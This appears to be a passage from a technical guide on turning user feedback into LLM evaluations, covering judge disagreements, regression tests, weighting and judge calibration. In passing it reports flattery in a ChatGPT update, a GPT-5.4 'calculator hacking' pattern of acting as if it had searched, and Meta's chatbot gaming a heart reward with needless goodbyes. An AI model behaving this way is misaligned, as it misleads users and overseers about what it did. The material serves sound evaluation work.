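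The researchers then tested whether LLM judges could detect these faults when told what to look for. For each type of fault, they matched every output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, so always predicting "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of four LLM judges did significantly better than that, even with the user's papers, a definition of the fault and six worked examples. Using fewer examples or asking directly about satisfaction didn't help.

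A judge could fail this demanding test and still be useful. Suppose a judge flags half of the disliked outputs and a quarter of the liked ones. It will be right 67% of the time, no better than a judge that always predicts "liked". Yet users will have disliked half of the outputs it flags, compared with a third of all outputs. A developer could use that judge to decide which outputs to read first, but not to estimate how many users were satisfied.

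Some reasons for disliking an output would also be very difficult to infer, and in these cases the user's opinion is the ground truth. For example, users rejected true statements about their papers because they considered them unimportant, and turned down suggestions because they doubted that the system could carry them out.

Information about the user can help an LLM judge when past behaviour is a good guide. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested a judge that was given a written summary of each person's listening history. The judge identified 66% of the episodes that strongly conflicted with the preferences of the 47 participants. A developer would also need to know how often it wrongly flagged other episodes. Podcast listeners tend to keep similar tastes from week to week, but a researcher's old papers may not show what they need when they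 ask a new question.

Training a judge on user feedback can also help, but perhaps not by much. In *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025), a judge trained on developers' reactions to AI-written code reviews predicted 62% of 200 thumbs ratings correctly, while a general-purpose model without that training predicted 56%. Half of the ratings were positive, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

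### Sorting disagreements into four cells

Users and judges make different mistakes, so their disagreements are a good place to look for faults that one of them missed. To find these disagreements, a developer needs both a user label and a judge verdict for each response. The judge should score each response without the user's next message, because it may repeat a complaint such as "that's wrong" if it sees one. The developer can then sort the responses into four cells by user label and judge verdict.

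| User | Judge | Typical contents | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Good responses, and polished ones with errors that neither noticed | Check a small random sample |
| Approves | Rejects | Errors the user couldn't see, flattery, unsafe help, or sound answers in a style the judge dislikes | Send to experts |
| Rejects | Approves | Plausible mistakes, needs the user never mentioned, appropriate refusals or unwelcome facts | Send to experts |
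| Rejects | Rejects | Garbled, irrelevant or plainly incomplete responses | Group by fault and fix |

If the assistant gave a customer the wrong date for the kettle and the customer thanked it, a judge with the order record would reject a response that the user had approved. If the employee using the assistant corrected the date in its draft after calling the warehouse, the employee would be rejecting a draft that the same judge approved. People and judges can also agree and both be wrong. In GAUGE, both the human panel and the better-informed judge liked the conversation in which the agent left one T-shirt order unchanged.

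Suppose 500 responses each have one label from a user and one from an LLM judge. Both approve 330 responses and both reject 40. The user alone approves 60, and the judge alone approves 70. They agree on 74% of the responses, but because both approve most of them, chance would produce 67% agreement, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.22. If experts review only the disagreements, they have to read 130 responses instead of 500.

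The size of each cell depends partly on how strict the judge is. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 gave the chatbot's answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while human raters gave them 1.24, and agreement between GPT-5.4 and the raters was low (kappa 0.14). A judge this lenient will approve many responses that users reject. The developer should therefore keep the judge's model and prompt fixed when comparing cells from month to month.

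Experts should see everything relevant to the response, including the order record and the user's message, but not whether the user or the judge approved it. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, six people rated how well each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on changes to code) described the change and the reason for it. On each criterion, their scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for nearly half of the messages. Two experts should therefore label each case independently and be free to say that the response is acceptable but open to dispute. Without that option, a difference of opinion will look like an error by the user or the judge.

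The experts also need to record why the user and judge disagreed, because the reason determines what to do next. If the judge lacked the order record, the developer can supply it. If the judge marked down a sound answer for its plain formatting, the scoring instructions need to change. If the complaint is based on an unrecorded phone call or personal taste, the developer can treat it like an ungrounded or personal edit.

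For responses that only the judge approved, the developer can also run the judge again with the user's message included. If the judge now rejects the response, the message may have revealed a fault, or the judge may just have deferred to the user. The developer can tell which by checking whether the experts also rejected the response. If the judge still approves a response that the experts consider wrong, more context from the user is unlikely to correct the judge's error.

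The experts might side with the user in 50 of the 70 cases that only the judge approved, and with the judge in 45 of the 60 that only the user approved. That would show the developer where each source tends to fail, but not how accurate either is overall, because the experts read only disagreements about responses that users had reacted to. To estimate the judge's accuracy across all traffic, the developer would also need to audit a random sample of responses.

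## Choosing offline test cases from user feedback

Developers can build an offline test set from the failures that experts confirm when they review disagreements between users and judges. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, because early changes to a product tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small set. If the product already has users, Anthropic suggests looking for failures in the bug tracker and support queue, and starting with those that affect users most.

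A test set built from failures that users reported can show whether an old fault has returned. It can't show how often the model fails overall, because the developer chose the cases on which it had already failed. Dashboards show both the result on this set and the overall failure rate as percentages, so the two are easy to confuse.

### From logged feedback to a permanent test

To turn a complaint into a test, the developer first has to recover the model's input, as with an edit. The developer leaves the complaint out of that input, because including "that's wrong" would make the task easier than the original.

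Developers can also look for failures that users never reported. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and to work out whether the assistant was responsible. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, which could have meant either certain cells or entire rows. The assistant's macro deleted entire rows, and the user discovered this only after running it. Violations may still be rare even at twice the usual rate, so a worsening mood only helps developers choose which conversations to check.

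Next, the developer removes personal data. Invented names, addresses and order numbers can replace the real ones, as long as the name in the customer's email still matches the name in the order record. The developer then runs the old model on the cleaned version several times. If it never fails, the replacements may have removed whatever caused the failure.

One broken help page can produce 200 nearly identical complaints, and a test set containing all of them would mostly measure that one fault. The developer can group similar cases, keep a few from each group and record how many cases each group had.

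Someone then has to confirm that each response was wrong and decide whether the complaint would apply to other users who make the same request. The developer leaves out complaints that reflect one person's taste or depend on information the model never had, just as with personal and ungrounded edits.

The pass criterion has to be clear enough that two experts working independently would reach the same verdict. Anthropic also advises writing a reference solution that passes, to prove that the task is possible and the grader works. If a strong model fails a task many times and never passes, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such problems and gave the model a less restrictive setup, its score rose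 to 95%.

Finally, the developer has to keep the test case and its near-copies out of the training data. If one of the 200 complaints about the help page becomes a test and the other 199 are used for training, the model may pass without learning anything more general. Assigning each group of similar cases entirely to testing or entirely to training prevents this. The risk is particularly high with feedback because the same button can supply both test cases and training data. Anthropic's help pages, for example, have described submitting feedback as explicit permission to train on a conversation. Rewriting a prompt until 50 test cases pass has a similar effect to training on them, so the developer should also keep some cases that nobody looks at while making changes.

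### An edit and a complaint as test cases

Suppose the shop's assistant put the wrong date in its draft of the kettle email, even though the order record already gave 19 June. Another time, an employee asked when a kettle would reach the customer, and the assistant gave the date the warehouse would dispatch it. The developer could turn the employee's edit and complaint into these tests.

| | Edit | Complaint |
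|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The employee changed "12 June" to "19 June" | "No, I wanted the delivery date, not the dispatch date." |
| Saved input | The customer's email and the order record | The employee's question and an order record with both dates |
| Confirmed failure | The draft contradicted the record | The response answered a different question |
| Holds for other users? | Yes, any customer needs the right date | Yes, the question was about arrival |
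| Pass criterion | The draft gives 19 June as the delivery date and no other delivery date | The response gives the delivery date, and labels the dispatch date correctly if it mentions it |

A program could check the first criterion if it treated "June 19" and "19/6" as the same date. The second may need an LLM judge, because checking it means working out which date the response presents as the delivery date.

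An assistant that always gave a delivery date, even when the record had none, would pass both tests and mislead other customers. The developer also needs a matching case in which the record has no delivery date and the assistant has to say so. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in Claude. Testing only questions that required a search could have produced a model that searched for almost everything, so the team added questions that Claude should answer from what it already knew.

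Feedback may not supply these matching cases. Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a request, but they have little reason to complain when it grants one it should have refused. A test set based only on complaints could therefore favour a chatbot that never refuses.

### Deriving criteria from thousands of comments

Writing a criterion by hand for every complaint takes time, and many complaints concern the same few qualities. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) used language models to condense comments from users of Abridge's medical scribe into a list of yes-or-no questions.

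GPT-4o generated 97 questions from about 7,700 comments on the assessment and plan section of notes, which it processed in eight batches. The researchers merged similar questions and removed those that didn't apply to every consultation or couldn't be answered without another section of the note, leaving 50.

They then tested whether an LLM judge could apply each question. For each one, they took ten notes that had passed, had a language model rewrite them so that they should fail, and counted how many failures the judge noticed. They dropped ten questions on which it noticed fewer than 70%, including one about avoiding unnecessary speculation. From the remaining 40, they looked for the set with the highest value of

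score = α*C* + (1 − α)*D* − λ*k*

where *C* is the share of comments that the questions cover, *D* measures how little the questions overlap in the comments they cover, and *k* is the number of questions. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.0005, the best set had 25 questions. These settings put only a small penalty on length. If overlap stays the same, an extra question is worth adding once it covers about eight more of the 7,700 comments.

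For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote ten questions without reading any feedback. These covered 97.8% of the comments, almost as many as the feedback checklist's 98.8%. Coverage is evidently a weak test, because a broad question, such as whether the plan is detailed enough, is relevant to many complaints.

The feedback checklist had a clearer advantage in other tests. Its scores fell when the researchers repeated or shuffled sentences in a note, while scores on the ten-question list didn't change significantly. In 109 pairs of notes that Abridge's clinical experts had compared, the preferred notes scored significantly higher on the feedback checklist but not on the ten-question list. Some of this advantage may come from having 25 questions instead of ten, since a longer list can detect smaller differences.

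The evidence from star ratings is limited. The feedback questions distinguished one-star from five-star ratings with 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for the other list. Always guessing one star would also have been right 62% of the time, because there were 1,113 one-star ratings and 680 five-star ones. The predictions were based on which questions matched the user's written comment, not on whether the note passed them, so they don't show that the checklist can predict a rating from the note alone.

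Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses faults nobody complains about. When they test the judge, they also discard questions it can't apply, even if those questions matter to clinicians. A developer could give those questions to human reviewers. The researchers didn't verify that the rewritten notes really failed, so some of the discarded questions may have been sound.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) starts from comments that reviewers attached to particular passages of a text. A language model drafts a rubric (a set of written criteria) from these comments. Each criterion describes when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from similar criteria, with examples. A model then uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer wrote about each passage. Another model compares the predictions with the real comments, identifies which criteria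 were too broad, unclear or missing, and revises the rubric. The researchers repeated this for ten rounds.

An LLM judge scored predictions on new texts from 0 to 10 on how well they matched the reference comments. Across nine tasks, the average was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the refined version, so most of the improvement came from the first draft. The refined rubrics raised the average by only about 0.6 points on the two tasks with real comments (reviews of research proposals and of essays), compared with about 2.4 points on the seven tasks whose comments a language model had written from existing rubrics. Criteria are probably easier to recover from comments written to illustrate them than from a working reviewer's remarks.

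Predicting a reviewer's comments also doesn't show that the reviewer was right. The comments on the research proposals all came from one person, so the rubric may include that person's preferences, as with one user's edits.

Learning written criteria from user behaviour is a slightly older idea. Yoshida and colleagues cite SPUR, a 2024 method by Lin, Neville and colleagues that learned rubrics for satisfaction from whole dialogues and tested them by predicting satisfaction in other dialogues. These rubrics measure satisfaction rather than task success.

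### Catching regressions and estimating quality

A regression is a new or returning fault in something the model used to do well. To catch regressions, a developer should oversample past failures, because every version handles most ordinary requests easily and testing on them finds few regressions. Anthropic says a regression set should have a pass rate of nearly 100%, so that any drop is a warning. To estimate how often the model fails in use, the developer instead needs cases that represent all traffic.

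The same expert labels can serve both purposes if the developer records how likely each response was to be selected for review. The estimated number of failures is then

*F* = Σ *y*ᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum covers all the reviewed responses, *y*ᵢ is 1 if response *i* was a failure and 0 if it wasn't, and πᵢ is the probability that the developer would select it. This is inverse-probability weighting. A response that had a 1% chance of selection stands for 100 responses.

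Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, of which 300 receive a thumbs-down. Experts review all 300 and a random 1% of the others.

| Group | Responses | Reviewed | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | 300 | 300 | 240 | 1 | 240 |
| All others | 9,700 | 97 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 397 | 245 | | 740 |

The estimated overall failure rate is 740 out of 10,000, or 7.4%, compared with 80% among responses with a thumbs-down. Pooling the 397 reviewed cases without weights would give 62%, which matches neither rate. Based on the random sample, an estimated two-thirds of the failures received no thumbs-down.

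The developer sets the sampling probabilities here, and so doesn't have to guess why people click, as they would when weighting by users' propensity to rate. The estimate is still imprecise, because each failure in the small sample adds 100 to the total. With five failures in 97 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 4% to 14%. If experts reviewed 970 of the other responses and found 50 failures, the estimate would be almost the same, but the interval would narrow to about 6% to 9%.

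The difference between failure cases and ordinary traffic is far larger at OpenAI than in this example. One of its test sets consists of difficult production conversations and is built around cases that its existing models handled badly. According to the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI's safety report on that model, error rates on this set "are not representative of average production traffic". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5 produced disallowed harassment in 24.1% of the difficult cases but in only 32 of every 100,000 production responses, about 750 times less often.

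Using real prompts therefore doesn't make a test set representative. OpenAI says that many of its traditional evaluations also come from production traffic. The reliability of an estimate depends on how the developer selected the prompts.

### Why old failures flatter a new model

A failure set can make a new model look better than the old one even if nothing has improved. Models don't always give the same response to the same request, so the old model failed some of these cases by chance, and an equally good model may pass them.

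Suppose the old model always fails on 100 requests and fails 10% of the time on each of another 1,000. Running it once on all 1,100 produces about 200 failures, 100 from each group, which the developer saves as a test set. If the old model is run on the set again, it will fail the first 100 cases but only about ten of the others. Its failure rate on the set falls from 100% to about 55%, even though the model hasn't changed.

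In general, if *p*ᵢ is the old model's probability of failing on request *i*, its expected failure rate when it repeats its own failures is

Σ *p*ᵢ² / Σ *p*ᵢ

In the example, this is (100 × 1² + 1,000 × 0.1²) / (100 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.1), or 110/200.

If the old model fails on about 55% of the set when rerun and a new version fails on 50%, the new version has improved by about five percentage points, not fifty. The developer can measure this only by rerunning the old model with the same judge, instructions and saved records. Rerunning each case several times also shows which failures are consistent. A model that passes a case 75% of the time will pass three times in a row only 42% of the time, so the developer has to decide in advance whether one success is enough, which it probably isn't for an assistant that writes to customers.

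Occasional failures still matter, but measuring them takes many runs. The developer would need about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level.

A rerun corrects for luck, but not for the models having different weaknesses. If the new version makes as many mistakes as the old one but on different requests, it will do well on a test set of the old model's failures, which contains none of the requests on which the new version does worse. To find those, the developer needs a sample that includes requests the old model handled well.

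Williams and colleagues compared the two approaches on real releases. For a representative test, they took ChatGPT conversations from before each release, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next response. They then looked at 13 instances in which the production rate of a type of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one GPT-5 model and the next. The representative test predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the difficult cases predicted it in only seven. For example, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses in production but rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult cases.

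Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult cases concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the tests, so the results couldn't be used to predict a change. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the advantage was narrower, at 20 correct predictions to 16.

The representative test did not consistently predict exact rates well either. For GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for something. The test predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but production had 35.2. To find the source of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The results still differed from production even though the model and the source of the conversations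 were the same, so most of the largest errors came from the test setup. A developer with a smaller product can use the same comparison to check that saved records and tools behave as they did for real users.

### Tests built from praised answers

Choosing cases in which the old model did well has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, the old model gives a good first answer to about 900 of the 1,000 requests on which it sometimes fails. If users praise those answers and the developer saves the requests as test cases, the old model starts with a perfect record. It would fail about 90 of the 900 on a second attempt, so an equally good new version would appear ten percentage points worse.

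Using a praised response as the reference answer adds another bias, because a new version then scores well for resembling the old one. Users can also praise a response for the wrong reasons. A developer who saved users' favourite responses from the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 as reference answers would have rewarded later versions for flattery.

Developers can still use praised answers to find what a new version mustn't break. They can take the request, check the answer independently and write a criterion for the part that was correct. If a customer thanks a shop's assistant for explaining how to descale a kettle, the test should check whether the steps are correct and safe, rather than whether the customer would be pleased with them.

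### From a failed test to a fix

Developers may not know what to change even after running a sound test. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem they call the results-actionability gap. One practitioner had asked coworkers what they would do if their product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of how well the retrieved documents support its answers. The best answer was that they would "monitor for trends".

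Some feedback is too general to act on. A tester told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising. The team hadn't thought of this and accepted the criticism, but couldn't tell whether to change the chatbot's tone, persona, response length or the order of the conversation. Even a specific failure can have several causes, because the response depends on the model, its instructions, its settings and the system that retrieves documents for it.

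A saved test case makes it easier to separate these causes because the developer can change one part and rerun it, which isn't possible with a falling satisfaction score. If the assistant gives the wrong delivery date, the developer can check whether it retrieved the right order. If it didn't, the developer can insert the correct record and run the test again. A pass would point to the retrieval system, while another failure would suggest that the model or its instructions were also at fault.

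Van der Maden and colleagues recommend working out early how each part of a product is likely to fail, how the team would notice and what it could adjust. They also advise changing one thing at a time and recording the effect, since one team often started from scratch when it couldn't isolate a problem. These suggestions come partly from teams that seemed to be coping better, and the researchers didn't test them. Changing one thing at a time can miss faults that arise only from a combination of parts, which another practitioner described as a common difficulty.

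### Ageing and consent

Test cases become less useful as models improve. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5, its recent models had nearly perfect scores on its standard test for disallowed content, so the company introduced a harder set based on production conversations. Easy tests can still be worth running, and Anthropic suggests moving tasks that a model passes reliably into the regression set, where they can reveal a later decline.

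The right answer to a test case can also change. If a shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, a test that expects the assistant to refuse a refund on day 40 will penalise correct answers. Saving the old policy with the case keeps the test consistent, but the developer also needs new cases to check that the assistant applies the current policy.

Users' requests change too. OpenAI tested its models on WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024, and warned that old public chats may not reveal the same failures as current traffic. Williams and colleagues found that predictions from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from more recent ChatGPT conversations. About 64% of the time, WildChat still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. Old cases therefore retain some value, but a developer who wants to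 estimate current quality should regularly draw a new random sample. Running both the old and new versions of the model on each sample helps separate changes in the model from changes in the requests.

Consent limits which conversations a developer can use. For their main experiments, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information automatically. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct for conversations that the developer may not use, because they have no chance of being selected.

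Users sometimes give permission for their conversations to be used in testing by submitting feedback. Anthropic tests how Claude responds to people in distress by taking real conversations that users shared anonymously through its feedback button and having newer models continue them from partway through. This is a good test of whether a model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong. It doesn't show how often a newer model would let a conversation go wrong, because an older model wrote the earlier responses and users chose which conversations to share.

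Permission to use a user's data may also end while a test case based on it is still in use. A developer who promises to delete data on request needs to trace each test case to its source, which is harder once names have been removed. If the failure depends on a simple fact, such as a delivery date, the developer can avoid this problem by inventing an order with the same fault and checking that the old model still fails on it.

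## Calibrating judges and offline scores with user feedback

An offline test set fixes the inputs, but each new response still needs a score. If an LLM judge provides it, the judge's mistakes affect the pass rate. A developer can correct the rate with trusted labels, and may want to use user feedback for this because it is the cheapest source of labels.

Developers calibrate either to correct the judge's error rate, so that its average score matches the share of responses that are actually good, or to predict from offline scores how users will react to a new version. User feedback is poorly suited to the first purpose because it comes from a self-selected group, but for the second it is what developers are trying to predict.

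### Correcting a judge with known error rates

A judge that approves or rejects each response can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity (*se*) is the share of correct responses that it approves, and its specificity (*sp*) is the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. If *t* is the true share of correct responses, the judge's approval rate is

*q* = *t* · *se* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *sp*)

The first term is the correct responses it approves, and the second is the incorrect ones it lets through. Solving for *t* gives the confusion-matrix correction:

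true rate = (*q* + *sp* − 1) / (*se* + *sp* − 1)

Suppose a judge approves 85% of responses, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. The true share of correct responses is then 0.45/0.55, or 82%. Out of 1,000 responses, 818 are correct, and the judge approves 777 of them. It also approves 73 of the 182 incorrect ones, for a total of 850 approvals.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and add a confidence interval. They point out that the uncorrected rate can be wrong in either direction. In the example, the judge's approval rate is too high when fewer than 89% of responses are correct and too low when more are. It also understates improvements, because a real gain of ten percentage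 points raises it by only 5.5.

In their simulations, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity scored 1,000 responses, and its error rates were estimated from 200 labelled responses. The usual 95% interval around the judge's approval rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval did about 95% of the time.

The correction depends heavily on specificity when what is being counted is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs. If such a classifier labelled 5% of the full set of 65,704 pairs as similar, the corrected share would be only about 2%, because most of the 5% would be false alarms. That estimate would depend on only three dissimilar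 pairs mislabelled as similar, and would assume that the error rates stay the same across the full set.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, which appeared in 2023, doesn't estimate the two error rates separately. Prediction-powered inference measures how far the judge is from the labels on average and adjusts its overall score by that amount:

estimate = judge's mean on all cases + mean of (label − judge's score) on the labelled sample

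Suppose the judge approves 85% of all responses. Experts label a random sample and find 79% correct, while the judge approved 86% of the same sample. The estimated share of all responses that are correct is 0.85 + 0.79 − 0.86 = 0.78. This is one point below the experts' figure because the judge's higher approval rate on the sample suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the rest of the traffic.

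Now suppose the developer uses thumbs ratings as the labels. In the earlier worked example of self-selection, 80% of responses satisfied the user but only 29% of the ratings were positive. If the judge approved 70% of the rated responses, the corrected estimate is 0.85 + 0.29 − 0.70 = 0.44. The correction moves the estimate from five points above the true satisfaction rate to 36 points below it.

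The method removes some of the bias. The judge scored the rated responses lower than the rest, and adjusting for this difference raises the estimate from 29% to 44%. But the formula treats the remaining gap between the thumbs and the judge as the judge's error, when much of it comes from who chose to click. Ten times as many ratings would narrow the interval around 44% without removing this bias.

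Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, tested this kind of selection on 46,418 records of house prices. They made expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to have a label as the others, then estimated how price was related to income and other variables. Every version of the method they tried was biased, and so was an analysis of the labelled houses alone. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

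### Choosing between the two corrections

With a random audit, both methods estimate the right quantity, but they differ in precision. The table applies them to the judge from the first example, which scored 10,000 responses, 82% of them correct. The third column assumes a random sample of 200 labels. The last column assumes that the developer deliberately labelled 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses.

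| Method | Estimate, random sample | 95% margin | Estimate, half of labels incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 82% | ±5.3 points | 50% |
| Confusion-matrix correction | 82% | ±7.4 points | 82% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 82% | ±4.7 points | 68% |

The confusion-matrix correction is less precise here than ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 labels. Dividing by *se* + *sp* − 1, which is 0.55 for this judge, magnifies any error in the estimated rates. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough for corrected scores to be more precise than the same number of human labels. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

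Prediction-powered inference does better with a random sample. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) improved it further by giving the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative. That would reduce the margin in the table to about 4.3 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the confusion-matrix correction for yes-or-no verdicts.

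The confusion-matrix correction has the advantage when the labelled sample contains an unusual share of failures, because it measures the judge separately on correct and incorrect responses. However, the judge must catch the failures in the sample as often as it catches others. User complaints are a quick way to find failures, but they mostly concern faults users can see, which a judge probably also catches more easily. If the judge rejects 75% of the failures that users complained about but only 60% of all failures, the formula gives 0.60/0.70, or 86%, which is further from the true 82% than the judge's uncorrected 85%.

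### How many labels, and which ones

A judge's scores add useful information only if they are fairly closely related to the labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels a corrected estimate is worth:

effective labels = *n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of labelled responses, *N* is the total number of responses, and ρ is the correlation between the judge and the labels. With 200 labels, 10,000 responses and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge's scores raise the effective number of labels to about 329. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6, and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2.

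High agreement doesn't make the correction unnecessary. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge that agreed with people at a kappa of 0.81 could still produce a "significant" difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A small bias towards one system is enough to cause this if the judge is consistent. Agreement among several judges doesn't rule out bias either. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* that judges can share a bias, so only experts who grade independently can show whether the scores are right.

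Arawjo advises developers to collect at least 30 random labels for each version of a model. The method needs that many to work properly, but 30 labels are too few to detect small changes. For the judge in the table, they would leave a margin of error of about 11 points.

The labels also have to be separate from those the developer used to improve the judge. Even reading the disagreements and adjusting the prompt makes the judge look more accurate on those cases than it is elsewhere. The effect can be serious. Song and colleagues trained a model on the same 1,000 houses they then used to correct it. For three of the four quantities they estimated, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time.

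### Predicting hearts at Meta

Before releasing a new version, a developer may want to predict how users will react to it. The biases in live feedback matter less here, as long as the developer claims only to predict the feedback.

Han and colleagues built a predictor from the heart emojis, or Love Reactions, that users gave Meta's chatbot. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts had the strongest positive association with retention. A first-day share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The researchers controlled for first-day usage, but users who already liked the chatbot might still be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

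The researchers trained a small Llama model to estimate how likely a chatbot's response was to get a heart, based on the response and the conversation before it. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so they raised the share to 10% in their million training examples. Given two later responses, only one of which had received a heart, the model scored that one higher about 85% of the time.

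To test the predictor as an offline evaluator, they had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the predictor's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in live A/B tests. Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly to earn hearts.

The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

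| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The largest increases came in role play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

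It also started saying goodbye for no reason. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version used phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" in the middle of conversations. One user who typed gibberish received a farewell after every message.

The loss of helpfulness is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues report a fall of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the other, but these percentages mean little because the score comes from a reward model and has no natural zero. If the score is on the usual scale for this kind of model, a drop of 0.25 means expert annotators would prefer the original version's response about 56% of the time. The safety violations come from a special set of prompts, and the paper gives no confidence interval for the increase.

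### What a correlation of 0.95 validates

The result is good evidence that, for ordinary updates to this chatbot, a higher predicted score usually meant more hearts. This is useful because running 10,000 prompts through a predictor is much quicker than running an A/B test. But with only ten versions, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Meta withheld the underlying numbers, so we can't rule out that one or two large changes account for much of the correlation. A high correlation can also hide mistakes in comparing similar versions, as it did in GAUGE.

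Han and colleagues conclude that the predictor can prevent the release of any model that would receive fewer hearts, but ten past tests can't support such a strong claim. The researchers do recommend using the score alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

The nearly perfect correlation also doesn't show that the scores are right in absolute terms. The average prediction for the version with no weight on hearts was 2.2%, about 22 times the live rate. This is unsurprising, since hearts were a hundred times as common in the training data as in real traffic. A developer could rescale the predictions.

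It also does not validate the predictor as a measure of quality. The researchers found the predictor poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones and considered it useful mainly for tone and style. When they trained the chatbot to raise the predictor's score, hearts increased as predicted, but the helpfulness score fell. Similarly, the A/B test of GPT-4o correctly showed that users liked the model, but OpenAI soon had to withdraw it.

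### Amazon's surrogate index

Meta could check its predictor against ten A/B tests and millions of messages. Zhao and colleagues studied a single update to Amazon's question-answering chatbot, with only 270 thumbs ratings from two successive months. They used a surrogate index, a technique economists developed to estimate long-term effects from short-term outcomes.

An automatic evaluator gave each response six scores between 0 and 1 for qualities such as keeping to its sources and answering every part of the question. The researchers fitted a model that predicts a thumbs rating from the six scores, then used it to predict ratings for responses that users had not rated. They estimated the effect of the update as the change in the average predicted rating.

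This works under three assumptions. Surrogacy means that the update affects ratings only by changing the six scores. Unconfoundedness means that the users of the two versions do not differ in any other way that influences ratings. Comparability means that the scores relate to feedback in the same way whether or not the user left a rating.

The researchers compared the results with direct estimates from the ratings. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, an estimate of −0.362 means a fall of about 36 percentage points.

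| Questions | Direct estimate | Responses used | Surrogate index | Responses used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theme targeted by the update | −0.362 | 200 | −0.029 | 1,264 |
| Sample from all themes | +0.164 | 134 | −0.059 | 3,302 |

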